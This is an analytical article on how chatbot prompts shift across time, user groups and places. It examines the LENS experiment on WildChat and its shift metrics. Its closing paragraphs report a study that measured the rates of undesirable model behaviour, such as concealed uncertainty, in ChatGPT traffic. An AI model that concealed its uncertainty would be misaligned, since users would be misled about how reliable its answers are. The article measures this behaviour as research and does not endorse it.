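MAUVE converts this into a similarity, $\exp(-c\,\text{KL})$, which is 0.72 with the usual scaling constant $c = 5$. By symmetry, Q has the same similarity to R. MAUVE then repeats the calculation for all other mixtures, from almost all P to almost all Q, plots the two similarities against each other and takes the area under the curve. This area is the score, which is about 0.82 here and would be 1 if the two sets were identical. If P were 90% programming and 5% each of the others, and Q were 90% facts, the score would be below 0.04.

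MAUVE can't detect changes within a cluster, such as a move from one programming language to another. The absolute score also depends on the settings, so Pillutla and colleagues advise using it only for relative comparisons, with at least a few thousand texts in each set. Smaller samples tend to give higher scores, so LENS may slightly understate the shift.

The delta-score comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, where it has a different name. It measures how central a prompt $x$ is to the training set by its depth,

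$$D(x) = 2 - \text{average cosine distance from } x \text{ to the prompts in } P$$

and then compares a random training prompt $X$ with a random later prompt $Y$:

$$\Delta(P, Q) = \Pr[D(X) \le D(Y)]$$

A value of 0.5 means the later prompts are as central to the training set as the training prompts themselves, and a lower value means they lie further out. For comparison, a set of machine-made sentences in the 2023 paper scored 0.41 against the human-written set they imitate.

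Prompts can change while the delta-score stays near 0.5. If the training prompts are half programming and half stories, both kinds are equally central. If every later prompt were about programming, the score would still be near 0.5, even though the stories had disappeared. MAUVE would detect this change.

Perplexity here measures how well a model tuned on P predicts the prompts in Q. No fixed value indicates "no shift", because some prompts are hard for any model to predict.

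BLEU, originally a measure of translation quality, counts how many sequences of one to four words the two sets share. It runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more similar wording. BLEU does not measure meaning. "How long do I boil an egg?" and "Cooking time for eggs" have no words in common. Two prompts built on the same template overlap heavily even if their subjects differ.

### The LENS experiment

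The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and first answer of 479,000 conversations classed as English, and removed exact duplicates.

They then formed 192 pairs of training and test data. Each test compares two models fine-tuned from the same base model. One, here called the mismatched model, was trained on prompts from a different period, group or place than the test prompts. The oracle was trained on data chosen to match the test data.

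| Axis | Mismatched model's data | Oracle's data | Test prompts | Examples per training set | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | all months up to an earlier one | all months up to the test month | one month | 10,000 | 64 |
| User group | another group | the same group | one of 8 groups | 10,000 | 56 |
| Place | another place | the same place | one of 9 places | 5,000 | 72 |

The "months" are twelve equal portions of the data in chronological order. The user groups are based on how early someone first appeared in WildChat and how many prompts they sent per day. Each IP address counts as one user. The places include California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

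The 192 pairs use 27 different training sets for the mismatched models. Three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) learned from each, which gives 81 mismatched models. The fine-tuning was light: one pass through the data with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. GPT-4o then judged which of the two models answered better on 100 prompts per pair. The results, averaged over the three base models, were:

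| Axis | MAUVE | Delta-score | BLEU | Perplexity measure | Mismatched model loses (%) | Wins (%) | Ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | – | – | – |

Users' prompts clearly shift. By MAUVE, they differ most between places, and even user groups score far below the 0.96 of random samples. The delta-score depends more than MAUVE on which model supplies the vectors. For shift over time, it is 0.405 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.496 with Llama3-8B. The second score means almost no shift, yet both models lose about 44% of comparisons.

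Some of the difference between places may come from language. The published prompt from Paris is in French, so the English filter was imperfect. Other examples suggest that a few very active people can write most of a place's prompts. Both published Pennsylvania prompts ask for a script about college sport, which looks like one person's habit.

### What does a 73% loss rate mean?

The loss rate measures how often the judge preferred the oracle, by any margin, so it can't be read as a drop in performance. At the tie rate in the time tests, two equally good models would each lose about 41% of comparisons. The observed loss rate of 44% is less than four points above that. Excluding ties, the oracle won 54% of the time comparisons, against 98% for user groups and 99% for places, so the 73% average combines a small effect with two very large ones.

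All four measures show the least shift across user groups, but mismatched models lose nearly twice as often there as on the time axis, so none of the measures predicts this pattern.

Part of the reason is that "oracle" means something different for time. When the test prompts come from month 7, the oracle's data come from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth match the test month. If the mismatched model was trained on months 0 to 3, half of the oracle's data come from those same months, so the two models should perform similarly. For user groups and places, the oracle is trained only on data that match the test, while the mismatched model sees none. We therefore can't tell from the loss rates whether a change of users does more harm than the passage of time.

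The time tests also run in only one direction, from older training data to newer prompts. Later months may contain better answers, since WildChat includes several OpenAI models. If so, the oracle might do better on old prompts too.

On the other two axes, Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair in both directions, and nearly every model lost badly on prompts from outside its own training group. Better data can't explain this, because if Tokyo's data were better than California's, the Tokyo model should do well on Californian prompts. Training-set size is not the cause either. Places had half as many examples as the other axes, but both models in a comparison always had the same number.

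Near-duplicate prompts could give the oracle an unfair advantage. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains models to imitate chatbot users, found that many WildChat prompts repeat a template with small changes, and that one template appeared in up to 81,196 conversations. It removed the near-duplicates and put different users in the training and test data. Seegmiller and Preum removed only exact duplicates and don't describe separating users. If one person sent the same template hundreds of times, some copies could land in the oracle's training data and others in the test data, while the mismatched model would train on none. In a small sample they read by hand, Seegmiller and Preum found several variations of one template from a high-volume group.

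But near-duplicates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Seegmiller and Preum describe the prompts of low-volume users as varied, so the oracle should have less of an advantage on them, and loss rates should differ considerably between groups. Instead, loss rates varied about as much as they would by chance. Their standard deviation across user-group pairs was 2 to 4 points, depending on the model, while chance would produce about 3.4 points with 100 prompts per test and a loss rate around 87%.

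This small spread also weakens the claim that more shift does more harm. MAUVE varied widely between pairs of user groups, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, while the loss rate barely changed. The other axes show some sign of a relationship. Losses tend to rise as the gap in time grows, and the model trained on prompts from Tokyo, which are unusually similar to California's (MAUVE 0.54), lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts instead of the usual 88%. Even so, the measures of shift can at best roughly predict harm within an axis, and they don't predict which axis will do more harm.

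The experiment lacks a control with no shift. The researchers drew 72 random pairs of prompt sets to set baselines for the four measures, but they did not report loss rates for models trained on such sets. Two models trained on separate samples from the same user group should each lose a little under half of their comparisons. If one of them lost 87%, the set-up would be at fault. Without this check, it is hard to accept that ordinary differences between users explain a 98% win rate between two lightly tuned copies of the same base model.

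### Why perplexity barely registered the shift

The perplexity measure was slightly lower for user groups than for random samples, which would put the shift between users below the no-shift baseline. For places it was about twice the random value, but it varied so much between pairs that the difference is hard to interpret. The reported values are also below 1, the minimum for an ordinary perplexity, so they must be on some other scale.

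Seegmiller and Preum suspect pretraining is responsible, because base models are trained on so much text that few prompts are unfamiliar, regardless of which prompts are used for fine-tuning.

A second reason is that supervised fine-tuning usually leaves prompts out of the loss. This is the default in LlamaFactory, the software they used, according to its settings guide, *Arguments*, and the paper mentions no change to it. The perplexity of a prompt would then mostly reflect pretraining. Chatterjee and colleagues found that tuning on answers alone even lowers the probability a model gives to prompts from its own training set, while the probability of the answers stays about the same.

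A model trained to predict prompts should be better at measuring drift. *Flipping the Dialogue* trained the base version of Llama3-8B on the user messages in WildChat conversations. On a separate collection of conversations, it predicted what people wrote much better than instruction-tuned models did, especially their opening messages. Nobody seems to have used such a model to measure shift between groups of users. Researchers would also need to compare the model's perplexity with that of a model trained on everyone's prompts, to separate unfamiliar prompts from those that are merely hard to predict.

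### Do users change, or do new users arrive?

Later prompts in WildChat tend to be longer and more detailed, and Seegmiller and Preum suggest that users' expectations change as they get to know the models. A larger study, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), points to a different cause. It followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024. Across the service, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks in six months, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less, and most of the overall change came from new users with different habits.

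If WildChat is similar, prompts shift over time largely because different users are writing them, and the two axes in LENS partly measure the same thing. An operator could then detect much of the drift by comparing new users' prompts with those of existing users.

A single popular template could also make prompts look longer and more elaborate on average, even if most people wrote as before. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) examined about 27,000 conversations from a later, larger version of WildChat, and 4,335 of them used variations of one viral 2023 template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. One of the three later prompts that Seegmiller and Preum publish as examples is also a Midjourney template.

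WildChat also over-represents heavy users. Its users' tasks and subjects most resemble those of Copilot's most active users, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn that findings from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the demographic make-up of WildChat's users is unclear because they are anonymous.

### What this means for large general assistants

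LENS is most relevant to a company that tunes a small model on its own customers' prompts and then gains a new kind of customer. Each of its models was trained on 5,000 or 10,000 examples, which came from a single slice of users in the tests on user groups and places. Developers of general assistants train on far more varied requests, so prompts from a new city would rarely be new to the model in the same way. Loss rates were about the same at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to show what happens in much larger models.

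OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) provide more direct evidence on large assistants in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five recent OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new final answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then measured the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as concealed uncertainty, and used them to predict the rates in current ChatGPT traffic. Although the prompts were two to three years old, the predictions were off by a factor of only about three on average, across behaviours whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude.

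For ordinary conversation, years of drift do not seem to have greatly changed how often these models misbehave. This test is looser than LENS in one respect, since a threefold error could hide a substantial change, and it measures misbehaviour instead of the quality of answers. For six kinds of behaviour linked to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. WildChat offers few examples of the long tasks that people now give to agents, because its chats are mostly short. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.
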